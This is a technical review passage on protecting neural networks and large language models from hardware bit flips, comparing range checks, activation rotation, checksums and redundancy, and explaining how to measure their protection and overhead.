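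The low SDC rates also suggest that the widened bounds rarely do harm by clipping fault-free values. If clipping alone had made the answer to one of a test's 50 questions wrong, the SDC rate for that test would have been at least about 2%. But the models generated only 60 tokens for a question and 180 for a mathematics problem. When a model reasons for thousands of tokens, or switches from English to program code, its activations have many more chances to go outside the range found in its prompt.

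### When a weight is already corrupt

FT2 relies on error-correcting codes to protect memory and assumes that at most one fault occurs per inference. Its 11 million tests injected faults only into the outputs of linear layers, so none involved a corrupted weight.

*Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers* (Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues, 2026) cites neutron tests by Roquet and colleagues in which error correction on graphics processors reduced silent data corruption but did not eliminate it. Particle strikes in the processor's shared memory or scheduler still produced infinities, NaNs and very large numbers.

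A bit flip in a weight before the first token would distort FT2's bounds. Suppose a layer's outputs normally run from −4 to 5, and a flip changes one weight from 0.05 to 3,277. An input of 0.3 then gives an output of about 983. FT2 records 983 as the layer's maximum and doubles it to set an upper bound of 1,966. The same weight produces similar values for every later token, and FT2 clips none of them, whereas a bound profiled on fault-free weights would have reduced them to 5.

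Sun and colleagues consider distorted bounds only after a one-time error during the first token. They argue that such an error mainly affects the bounds of one layer, and that a second fault in the same layer is very unlikely. This is reasonable for activation faults, but a corrupted weight repeats its error at every token, even without a second fault.

A designer can deal with this by running a few prompts on a clean copy of the model and storing the largest outputs. If a new prompt produces outputs many times larger, the program should reload the weights before it answers. Bounds on the weights would also help. For example, Ahmadilivani and colleagues copy each weight's top exponent bit into its two least significant fraction bits, then use the majority value of the three. In two small vision transformers, this preserved accuracy at higher fault rates than standard error correction did,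 and used no extra memory.

### The unprotected first token

FT2 has no bounds yet while the model generates the first token, so at that stage it only replaces NaNs with zero. Sun and colleagues argue that this is acceptable, partly because generating the first token took between 0.6% and 8.3% of the running time in their tests, so most faults would occur later.

They also tested OPT-6.7B on SQuAD 2.0 with bit flips only while the model generated the first token. Even for flips in exponent bits, the SDC rate was at most 0.41% when NaN values were replaced, compared with 8.56% for an unprotected model with faults at any stage. They explain that the first token of an answer is often an unimportant word such as "the", so a mistake there does little harm.

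Huang and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that models are most sensitive to activation faults while generating the first token. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a bit flip at this stage lowered Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy from 84.00% to 79.35%.

The two results are compatible. On BoolQ, the first token is the answer, and Huang and colleagues flipped bits only in the step that produces it. Sun and colleagues treated that step and the reading of the prompt as one stage, so most of their flips presumably hit earlier words in the prompt. FT2's unprotected start is therefore a small risk for long answers but a serious one for a model that replies with a single word or letter.

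The number format may also matter, because an unchecked bit flip can produce a far larger value in BF16 than in FP16. Huang and colleagues rank BF16 as the least resilient of the formats they compared, behind FP32, FP16 and quantized integers. Sun and colleagues tested FT2 in FP16 and FP32, but not in BF16.

Generating the first token twice and comparing the results would cover part of this gap. Huang and colleagues found that the comparison caught 82.20% of the harmful activation faults during the prompt and the first token. It wouldn't detect a corrupted weight, which would probably produce the same wrong token both times.

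### What other fault studies imply for range checks

Huang and colleagues flipped bits in different layers of the last block and measured accuracy on BoolQ. In all three models, flips in the down layer reduced accuracy the most, by 7 to 10 percentage points. These results agree with FT2's rule and help to show where range checks are most useful, although Huang and colleagues did not test any.

The combined gate and up layer in Phi was the most resilient, although FT2 treats the up layer as critical. However, Huang and colleagues measured the harm a fault does in an unprotected model, while Sun and colleagues measured the harm that remains when every other layer has a check.

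Huang and colleagues also ran Phi's down layers with 8-bit integers, a number format that itself restricts the range of values. Accuracy on BoolQ with a fault in the first-token stage rose from 79.35% to 81.74%, but fault-free accuracy fell from 84.00% to 82.93%. The change would therefore raise average accuracy only if such faults struck more than about three in ten inferences.

The studies disagree about where faults do the most damage. In Huang and colleagues' tests, it was in the last three or four blocks, because few layers remained to dampen the error. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, found that activation faults near the input were worse in GPT-2. Their tests corrupted a fixed share of the activations at once, whereas Huang and colleagues flipped one bit. The blocks after a fault may be able to dampen one error but not thousands. A designer who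 expects only single faults and can add only a few checks should probably start with the last blocks.

Chen, Tan and colleagues also propose a weight bound called FlipGuard. Of the 124 million weights in GPT-2, only 1,445 had a magnitude above 2. FlipGuard keeps all weights just below 2 during fine-tuning and resets the top exponent bit to 0 at inference. It also trains the model with random bit flips so that its outputs stay close to those of the uncorrupted model.

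The bound makes sense, but the reported accuracies are hard to believe. With one bit flipped in 1% of its numbers, unprotected GPT-2 still scored 75.61% on SST-2, a test of whether a sentence is positive or negative. Random flips at that rate would hit tens of thousands of top exponent bits, and in Ko and colleagues' tests, roughly one in 15 such flips was enough to reduce a larger model to near-guessing. Resetting the top exponent bit raised GPT-2's score only to 78.34%, and adding the training raised it to 80.58%. If the top bit causes most of the damage, the reset should have raised the score much more.

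Range checks on linear layers also miss some faults, such as flips in the KV cache, where a language model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens. FT2 checks a value when the model computes it but doesn't recheck the stored copy. Huang and colleagues found that a flip in this cache lowered accuracy on ARC by only 0.23 to 0.78 percentage points on average. In Phi, though, the effect depended strongly on the block, with accuracy at 82.50% after flips in the cache of block 8 and 73.33% after flips in that of block 9.

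The attention calculation between the linear layers is another gap in protection. Fast software computes it in one fused step without storing the intermediate scores, so there is nowhere to insert a separate check. *FT-Transformer* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) builds the protection into that step. Checksums verify the matrix multiplications and exponentials, and range restriction covers two quantities that softmax needs, the largest score and the sum of each row. This division makes sense because a checksum can detect an error that leaves a value within its normal range, which a range check would miss.

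### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large language models are mixture-of-experts models. Each block has several MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Huang and colleagues compared Phi-3.5-mini with a 41.9-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version.

A weight fault during prompt processing lowered BoolQ accuracy by 2.33 percentage points in the smaller model and by 1.50 in the mixture-of-experts model. Only 20% to 30% of the experts were active, so many flips hit unused weights. The mixture-of-experts model had a smaller advantage under activation faults, which can only hit parts that are running.

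Each test flipped one bit, regardless of the model's size. The mixture-of-experts model has about 11 times as many weights, so at the same fault rate it would receive about 11 times as many flips, which would more than cancel its advantage.

FT2 was tested on seven models, none of which uses a mixture of experts, and its way of setting bounds may not transfer easily to models that do. If no token in the prompt is routed to an expert that a later token uses, FT2 would have no recorded range for that expert. Sharing one range among all the experts in a block would avoid this, but the range could be too loose for some of them.

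The router is harder to protect by bounding activations, because a single error there can send a token to the wrong expert and severely reduce accuracy even if every value is within its normal range. Huang and colleagues consider such faults rare because the router holds less than 0.1% of the parameters. Its small size also means that storing several copies takes little extra memory. These copies would not protect the experts against deliberately chosen sign flips, which also stay within the normal range.

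### Rotating the activations instead of clipping them

A flipped weight in an 8-bit model can do great harm if it multiplies a very large activation, even though the weight itself is never very large. The defense in *Rotated Robustness* (March 2026) therefore spreads large activations over many channels before they reach the weights.

In Qwen2.5-7B, flipping one bit in a weight raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 6.13 to about 428,000. That weight multiplied a channel whose activations reached 141, the highest value in any of the layer's 3,584 channels. Known single-bit failures in OPT-125M and Llama-2-7B also involved channels in the top 0.3% of their layers by activation size.

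A linear layer multiplies its inputs X by its weights W. The method inserts a rotation Q, a matrix that changes the direction of a list of numbers but not its overall length:

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW)

The model stores the rotated weights QᵀW and rotates the activations as they arrive. Qᵀ reverses the rotation of the activations, so the output is the same apart from rounding.

Suppose a layer has four inputs, 8, 0, 0 and 0, and a bit flip changes one of its weights by 0.5. The output is wrong by 4 if the flip hits the first weight and correct otherwise. A suitable rotation turns the inputs into 4, 4, 4 and 4. A flip of the same size now causes an error of 2, whichever weight it hits.

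The rotation removes the worst case but makes the harmless flips slightly harmful, and the average squared error remains 4. This is worthwhile for a language model, which can tolerate many small errors but may collapse after a large one. The effect grows with the number of channels. A single outlier spread evenly over 4,096 channels shrinks by a factor of 64.

Rotation also makes a known attack harder to repeat. In the example, an attacker has to change all four stored weights by 0.25 to reproduce the original error of 4. In a real layer, the attacker has to change thousands of weights. The first version of *Rotated Robustness* reported that this would take 17,877 flips for Llama-2-7B and 17,494 for Qwen2.5-7B, and called such an attack physically impossible.

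A revised version from November 2026 uses a different rotation and makes more cautious claims. It reports that recreating one particular failure takes 12,197 flips in Llama-2-7B, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 1,906 in OPT-125M. It adds that these counts are not lower limits for every possible attack, since an adaptive attacker would look for a new failure.

In the paper's own tests, a step-by-step search for the most harmful bits raised the perplexity of the protected OPT-125M to 139 within 100 flips, well below the earlier figure of 1,906. The larger models stayed close to their normal perplexity, with Llama-2-7B at 5.31 and Qwen2.5-7B at 6.84 after 100 flips.

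A designer may not need this particular rotation. Some methods for compressing language models already rotate activations to reduce outliers, which make it hard to store numbers in few bits. One of these methods, QuaRot, made the known failures at least as hard to recreate as the purpose-built rotation did. After 100 chosen bit flips, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.25% on a set of general-knowledge questions with QuaRot and 71.50% with the purpose-built rotation. The purpose-built rotation had a clearer advantage in small models.

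Clipping and rotation suit different faults. Clipping needs a bound, acts only on numbers outside it, and can alter healthy values. Rotation has none of these drawbacks, so it can reduce the harm from a flip in an 8-bit value that stays within range. But it hardly helps when a BF16 weight becomes 10³⁸, because a number 64 times smaller is still far too large. Rotation also leaves the scale factors, normalization parameters and embeddings (the numbers that represent each token at the input) unprotected.

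## Testing the protected model and measuring its cost

Most published figures for protection and overhead depend on how the testers flipped the bits and timed the network. A designer therefore has to repeat the measurements on their own network, first without any faults.

### Accuracy without faults

The first test compares the network's accuracy with and without its bounds, on data not used to set them. Chen and colleagues set Ranger's bounds on training data and measured accuracy on a separate validation set. Seven of their eight networks kept exactly the same accuracy, and SqueezeNet's rose from 52.936% to 52.940%, a difference of two images out of 50,000.

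Counting the answers that change is better than comparing two percentages, because gains and losses can cancel out. If no answer changes in n inputs, the true rate of changes is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. With no changes on 1,000 images, the rate could therefore still be as high as 0.3%, and with none on 50 questions, it could be as high as 6%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, a tester needs 30,000 inputs with no changes.

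### Choosing which bits to flip

Tests should inject the kinds of faults expected in deployment. If the memory is unprotected, the injected weight faults should persist across inputs. If the concern is faults in the arithmetic circuits, each input should get a new activation fault.

Flipping only the bits likely to cause errors saves time but raises the measured SDC rate, about fourfold when Geissler and colleagues left out the fraction bits. If flips in the 23 fraction bits never cause a wrong answer, flipping only the other 9 of the 32 bits should multiply the rate by 32/9, or about 3.6, which is close to the increase they measured. An SDC rate of 1.8% would become 6.4% without the network being any more fragile.

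The same reasoning works for language models. Five of the 16 bits in FP16 are exponent bits, so restricting flips to those bits should multiply the SDC rate by about 3.2 if flips in the other bits are harmless. For OPT-6.7B without protection, Sun and colleagues measured an SDC rate of 2.62% with one random flip and 8.56% with one exponent flip, a factor of 3.3. Two random flips gave 4.87%, nearly twice the rate for one.

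The percentage by which a defense lowers the silent data corruption (SDC) rate is safer to compare across papers than the rate itself, because the choice of which bits to flip affects the rate similarly with and without the defense.

The fault rate used in a test can affect which defense looks best. *Rotated Robustness* compares several defenses at a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 15.5 million flips in Llama-2-7B. One of them, RADAR, zeroes any group of weights whose checksum no longer matches. At this rate, an average group of 512 weights contains more than one flip, so RADAR zeroed many groups and the model failed in all 1,000 runs, compared with only one run without any defense. RADAR is intended for a few chosen flips, and this test is a poor guide to how well it handles them.

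To estimate how often a model will give wrong answers in use, a tester also has to multiply its SDC rate by the rate at which faults occur. Suppose a car's processor suffers 1,000 arithmetic faults per billion hours. With Ranger's average SDC rate of 0.44%, it would produce 4.4 wrong answers in that time, within the car industry's limit of ten failures. With the unprotected rate of 14.92%, it would produce about 149. If the test covered only faults in exponent bits, the tester would have to multiply the SDC rate by the number of exponent faults, not by all 1,000.

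### How many trials are enough

Each trial either produces a wrong answer or doesn't, so the usual formula for a proportion gives the number of trials:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Here p is the expected SDC rate and m is the margin of error on each side, at 95% confidence. For an SDC rate near 0.5% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points:

n = 3.84 × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.001² ≈ 19,100

Measuring a wrong-answer rate near 0.5% to within 0.25 percentage points takes about 3,100 trials, and measuring it to within 0.05 points takes about 76,400. If 15 of 3,000 trials give wrong answers, the margin of error puts the rate roughly between 0.25% and 0.75%, a range far too wide to tell a defense with a rate of 0.5% from one with a rate of 0.4%.

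The formula doesn't work when there are no wrong answers, but the 3/n rule still does. LeNet with Ranger had no wrong answers in 5,000 trials, so its true SDC rate could be as high as 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Sun and colleagues tested 50 questions with 500 trials each and report margins of up to 0.368 points, which is what the formula gives for 25,000 independent trials at their highest SDC rate, 9.79%. But faults change the answers to some questions more often than others, so trials on the same question tend to have similar results.

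Statisticians correct for correlation between trials on the same question by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (k − 1) × r, where k is the number of trials per question and r is the correlation. With 500 trials per question, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the divisor about 6. The 25,000 trials are then equivalent to about 4,200 independent ones, and the margins of error become 2.4 times as wide. Chen and colleagues used only ten inputs per network, so the problem could be worse there. Spreading the same trials over thousands of inputs avoids it with little extra work.

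Geissler and colleagues ran 500,000 inferences with weight faults but used only 500 independent sets of faults, so the margin of error can be much larger than for 500,000 independent trials. If one set in 200 ruined nearly every image, the margin would be about 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.02.

### Worst cases and attackers

Averages can hide rare collapses. In *Rotated Robustness*, random flips raised OPT-125M's perplexity from about 25 to above 100 in 26 of 500 runs, and to 6,442 in the worst run. A tester needs about 3/q runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse, where q is the probability of a collapse in each run. That is about 60 runs for a model that collapses as often as this one, but 3,000 for a model that collapses once in 1,000 runs.

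With the paper's rotation, none of four larger models went above 100 in 1,000 runs each. This is strong evidence that the rotation protects Qwen2.5-7B, which failed in 34 runs without protection. But Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B failed only once each without protection, so the absence of failures with it could easily be luck.

The lowest accuracy in any trial is hard to compare between papers because it tends to fall as testers add trials. The accuracy that 99% of trials exceed is a steadier measure.

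If attacks are a concern, the test also needs an adaptive attacker who searches for weak points in the protected network itself. *Rotated Robustness* repeats this search for each defense and also looks for ways around it. Against RADAR, a second flip in the same group could cancel the first flip's effect on the checksum, so two flips were enough to recreate a failure that had originally taken one.

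Saturation can cause a search that follows the slope of the network's error to miss damaging bit flips, without making the network safer. This happens because saturation makes the slope zero for every value above the threshold. A tester should ignore the clipping when calculating the slopes, then switch it back on to measure the damage.

### Operation counts and clock time

Papers often measure overhead by counting arithmetic operations, which doesn't depend on the hardware. Ranger increased the operation count of Chen and colleagues' eight networks by 0.53% on average, ranging from 0.097% for VGG16 to 1.583% for SqueezeNet. Average inference time rose more, by about 2.4%, from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds.

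The gap between the increases in running time and operation count is wider than these averages show. The 0.53% average increase in operations weights every network equally, while slow networks dominate the average time. The total operation count of all eight networks rose by 0.10%, so the percentage increase in time was more than 20 times as large.

The operation count of a range check understates its running time because the check does very little arithmetic on each number. The processor fetches an activation from memory, compares it with the bound and writes it back, and moving the data takes far longer than the comparison. A convolution uses each number it fetches in many multiplications, so its operation count is a better guide to its running time.

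Suppose a processor can do ten operations in the time it takes to move one byte. A 32-bit activation is four bytes, so reading and writing it takes as long as 80 operations. Ranger applies its upper and lower bounds in two separate TensorFlow steps, so moving the data takes as long as 160 operations, although the check itself counts as only two. Fast local memory and software that merges the steps can reduce this time.

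Each separate step also takes a fixed amount of time to start. This matters most in language models, where a layer produces only a few thousand numbers per token. FT2 added 32.5 to 127.5 milliseconds to answers that took 1.35 to 6.4 seconds. If the smallest delay was for a 60-token answer and the largest for a 180-token one, each of the 72 to 128 checks per token took 4 to 10 microseconds. A modern graphics processor can move a few thousand numbers in well under a microsecond, so most of that time was probably spent starting the step.

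Fusing a check into a neighboring step removes both kinds of overhead, because the processor checks each value while still holding it and writes only the result to memory. Sun and colleagues merged the clipping and the NaN repair into one function by changing fewer than 20 lines of C++, but that function still runs as a separate step after the linear layer. Building it into the matrix multiplication would save more time but require custom multiplication code.

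The software library also affects which replacement rule is faster. PyTorch has a built-in function that saturates values in one step. Geissler and colleagues needed three steps for zeroing. They marked the values above the upper bound, marked those below the lower bound, and then set the marked values to zero. Saturation was therefore faster, but they thought the running times could not be compared fairly because the result depends on the library. The two rules should take about the same time if each is written as a custom fused operation.

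FitAct is slower because its smooth curve needs an exponential and a division for every activation, and the processor has to fetch a separate threshold for every neuron. On CIFAR-10, this raised ResNet50's running time from 9.820 to 10.869 milliseconds. After training, a designer could replace the curve with a plain cutoff at the same threshold, but would then have to measure accuracy again.

### Time, memory and preparation

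The table shows the measured costs of four methods. Ghavami and colleagues measured FitAct on an Nvidia Titan V, Sun and colleagues measured FT2 on an A100, and the figures for *Rotated Robustness* come from an H200 that processed eight prompts at a time.

| Method | Extra time | Extra memory | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranger, image networks | 2.4% on average | Two bounds per activation function | About 1 hour of profiling for VGG16, plus 1 to 320 seconds to insert the checks |
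| FitAct, image classifiers | 4.5% to 11.1% | 0.6% to 5.4% | 1 to 21 minutes of training |
| FT2, language models | 3.42% on average, 8.91% at worst | 288 to 512 bytes | No profiling |
| *Rotated Robustness*, language models | 5.2% to 14.1% for reading the prompt, 0.5% to 9.8% per generated token | 0.10% to 0.58% | One calibration run on 128 text sequences |

We can't rank the methods by these percentages, because the hardware, models and baselines all differ. A check that takes 0.1 seconds adds 3.3% to the running time of a model that answers in three seconds. If better software halves the model's running time, the same 0.1-second check adds 6.7%.

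A fair test changes only the protection. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) compares the running time of a matrix multiplication with and without a fused checksum on the same H100. The tester should also repeat the measurement enough times to see how much it varies. In the H200 tests, RADAR appeared to make OPT-125M generate tokens 1.4% faster. RADAR only adds work, so differences of that size or smaller may be noise, including the 0.5% at the low end of the rotation's range.

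Operation counts can understate the delay here too. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and outputs, the rotation adds about 0.56% to the arithmetic, but most of the measured delays are far larger. *Rotated Robustness* attributes the difference to moving activations, scheduling the extra steps and using the hardware less efficiently.

Preparation takes the longest for language models with profiled bounds. Sun and colleagues needed between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on an A100 to profile a model on 20% of a dataset's training examples, and up to 36.7 hours on an H100. Profiling for 217.5 hours adds 2.5% to the computing time of a model that runs on one A100 for a year, and a negligible share for a model that runs on thousands of processors. However, the designer may have to repeat the profiling after every round of fine-tuning.

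### Redundancy

The traditional alternative is triple redundancy, which runs the network three times and takes the majority answer. Chen and colleagues compared it with Ranger and other methods:

| Method | Share of SDCs prevented or detected | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Triple redundancy | 100% | 200% |
| Duplicating the most vulnerable parts | About 60% | 30% |
| Detecting value spikes | 99.5% | 74.48% |
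| Checksums on convolutions | 29.98% | Under 8% |
| Ranger | 97.05% | 0.53% |

The table's comparison favors Ranger. Ranger's 0.53% overhead is measured in operations, and the 2.4% rise in running time would be a fairer figure. The checksums score low because their inventors had tested them only on convolutions, so Chen and colleagues scaled the result down in proportion to the share of faults that hit those layers. Using checksums on the other layers as well could raise their score.

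Triple redundancy gives less protection than the 100% figure suggests. If all three copies read the same corrupted weights, they will give the same wrong answer, so triple redundancy works against memory faults only if each copy has its own weights.

Time limits can rule out redundancy. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car has to process each camera frame within 33 milliseconds. YOLOv5, an object detector, takes 25.5 milliseconds, which leaves 7.5 milliseconds for protection, or about 29% of the detector's running time. Running it three times in a row would take 76.5 milliseconds, so the car would need extra processors.

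A detector that reruns the network after an alarm can miss the same deadline. Rare alarms barely affect the average time, but a frame that triggers one takes at least 51 milliseconds. Range restriction avoids this delay because it corrects the value during the original run.

### Checksums

A checksum can verify a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Suppose a layer has inputs 1 and 2. The weights from the first input to the two outputs are 3 and 4, and those from the second are 5 and 6. The outputs are 13 and 16, which add up to 29. Adding up each input's weights in advance gives 7 and 11, and 1 × 7 + 2 × 11 is also 29. If a bit flip turns the 13 into 45, the outputs add up to 61 instead of 29, which reveals the error.

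A range check with a bound of 100 would let an erroneous value of 45 through. A checksum detects the error, but the system still has to correct it or repeat the calculation.

Building the checks into a chip keeps their overhead low. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) uses one checksum to cover a whole attention calculation, including softmax. This adds 5.3% to the circuit's area and less than 1.9% to its energy use.

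Recovery can add more overhead than detection. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (*ReaLM*, 2025) point out that conventional checksums trigger a correction for every error, even though language models tolerate many of them. Their circuit ignores small errors and repeats a multiplication only when enough large errors occur. It adds 1.42% to the chip's area and 1.79% to its power.

The protection was tested on simulated chips running at reduced voltage to save energy. Protecting the key layers of OPT-1.3B cut the rise in perplexity from 18.54 to 0.29 and used 23.11% less energy than earlier methods. The energy saving was only 2.4% to 3.4% for the output projections and the last MLP layers, where even a few large errors do harm.

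Designers who use ordinary graphics processors can't add circuits, and software checksums have the same memory limits as range checks. Huang and colleagues note that memory access already takes up most of a language model's inference time, and checksums add more memory traffic. They propose checking only the most vulnerable layers, which recovers most of the lost accuracy with a fraction of the overhead. But they estimated that overhead from operation counts, so the saving in running time could differ.

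RADAR verifies the protected weights by reading them all from memory a second time. In the H200 tests, this added only 2.2% to 4.9% to the running time while the models processed a prompt, because each weight is then used for thousands of tokens. During generation, each weight is used for only one token per prompt, and the second reading added 123% for Qwen2.5-7B. For eight prompts of 2,048 tokens with 200-token answers, these measurements imply that RADAR adds about 110% to the total running time and the rotation about 5%. The tests did not use RADAR's original implementation, so an optimized version might be faster.

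A corrupted weight stays corrupted, so checking less often can save time. In *LM-Fix*, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025) run a fixed test prompt through the model after each answer and compare the result with a stored one. They flipped 500,000 single bits in each of ten models. With a 200-token test prompt, the method detected between 91.1% and 99.8% of the flips and added 1.0% to 7.7% to the running time. The flips it missed were mostly in the least important bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity.

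Lengthening the test prompt to 1,000 tokens raised detection to at least 96.8%, but the overhead reached 28.9% in the slowest case. Repairing the weights without reloading the model takes another 1.9% to 5% of memory. The method can't catch one-time activation faults in the user's answer, because they are gone before the test prompt runs. A designer would still need range checks or checksums for those faults.

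*Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) examines a cheaper check that is itself a kind of range check. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how large a sum of products can be:

|x · w| ≤ ‖x‖ × ‖w‖

Here ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared inputs, and ‖w‖ is the same for the weights. The bound adapts to each input, needs no profiling and, apart from rounding errors, never flags a correct result.

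The bound can be very loose. With 4,096 inputs of size 1 and weights of size 0.05, the input and weight vectors have lengths of 64 and 3.2, so the bound is about 205. If the signs are random, a typical sum is only about 3. The check would therefore catch a value of 10³⁷ but miss an error of 100. The paper still prefers checksums for the routers of the mixture-of-experts models it tested.
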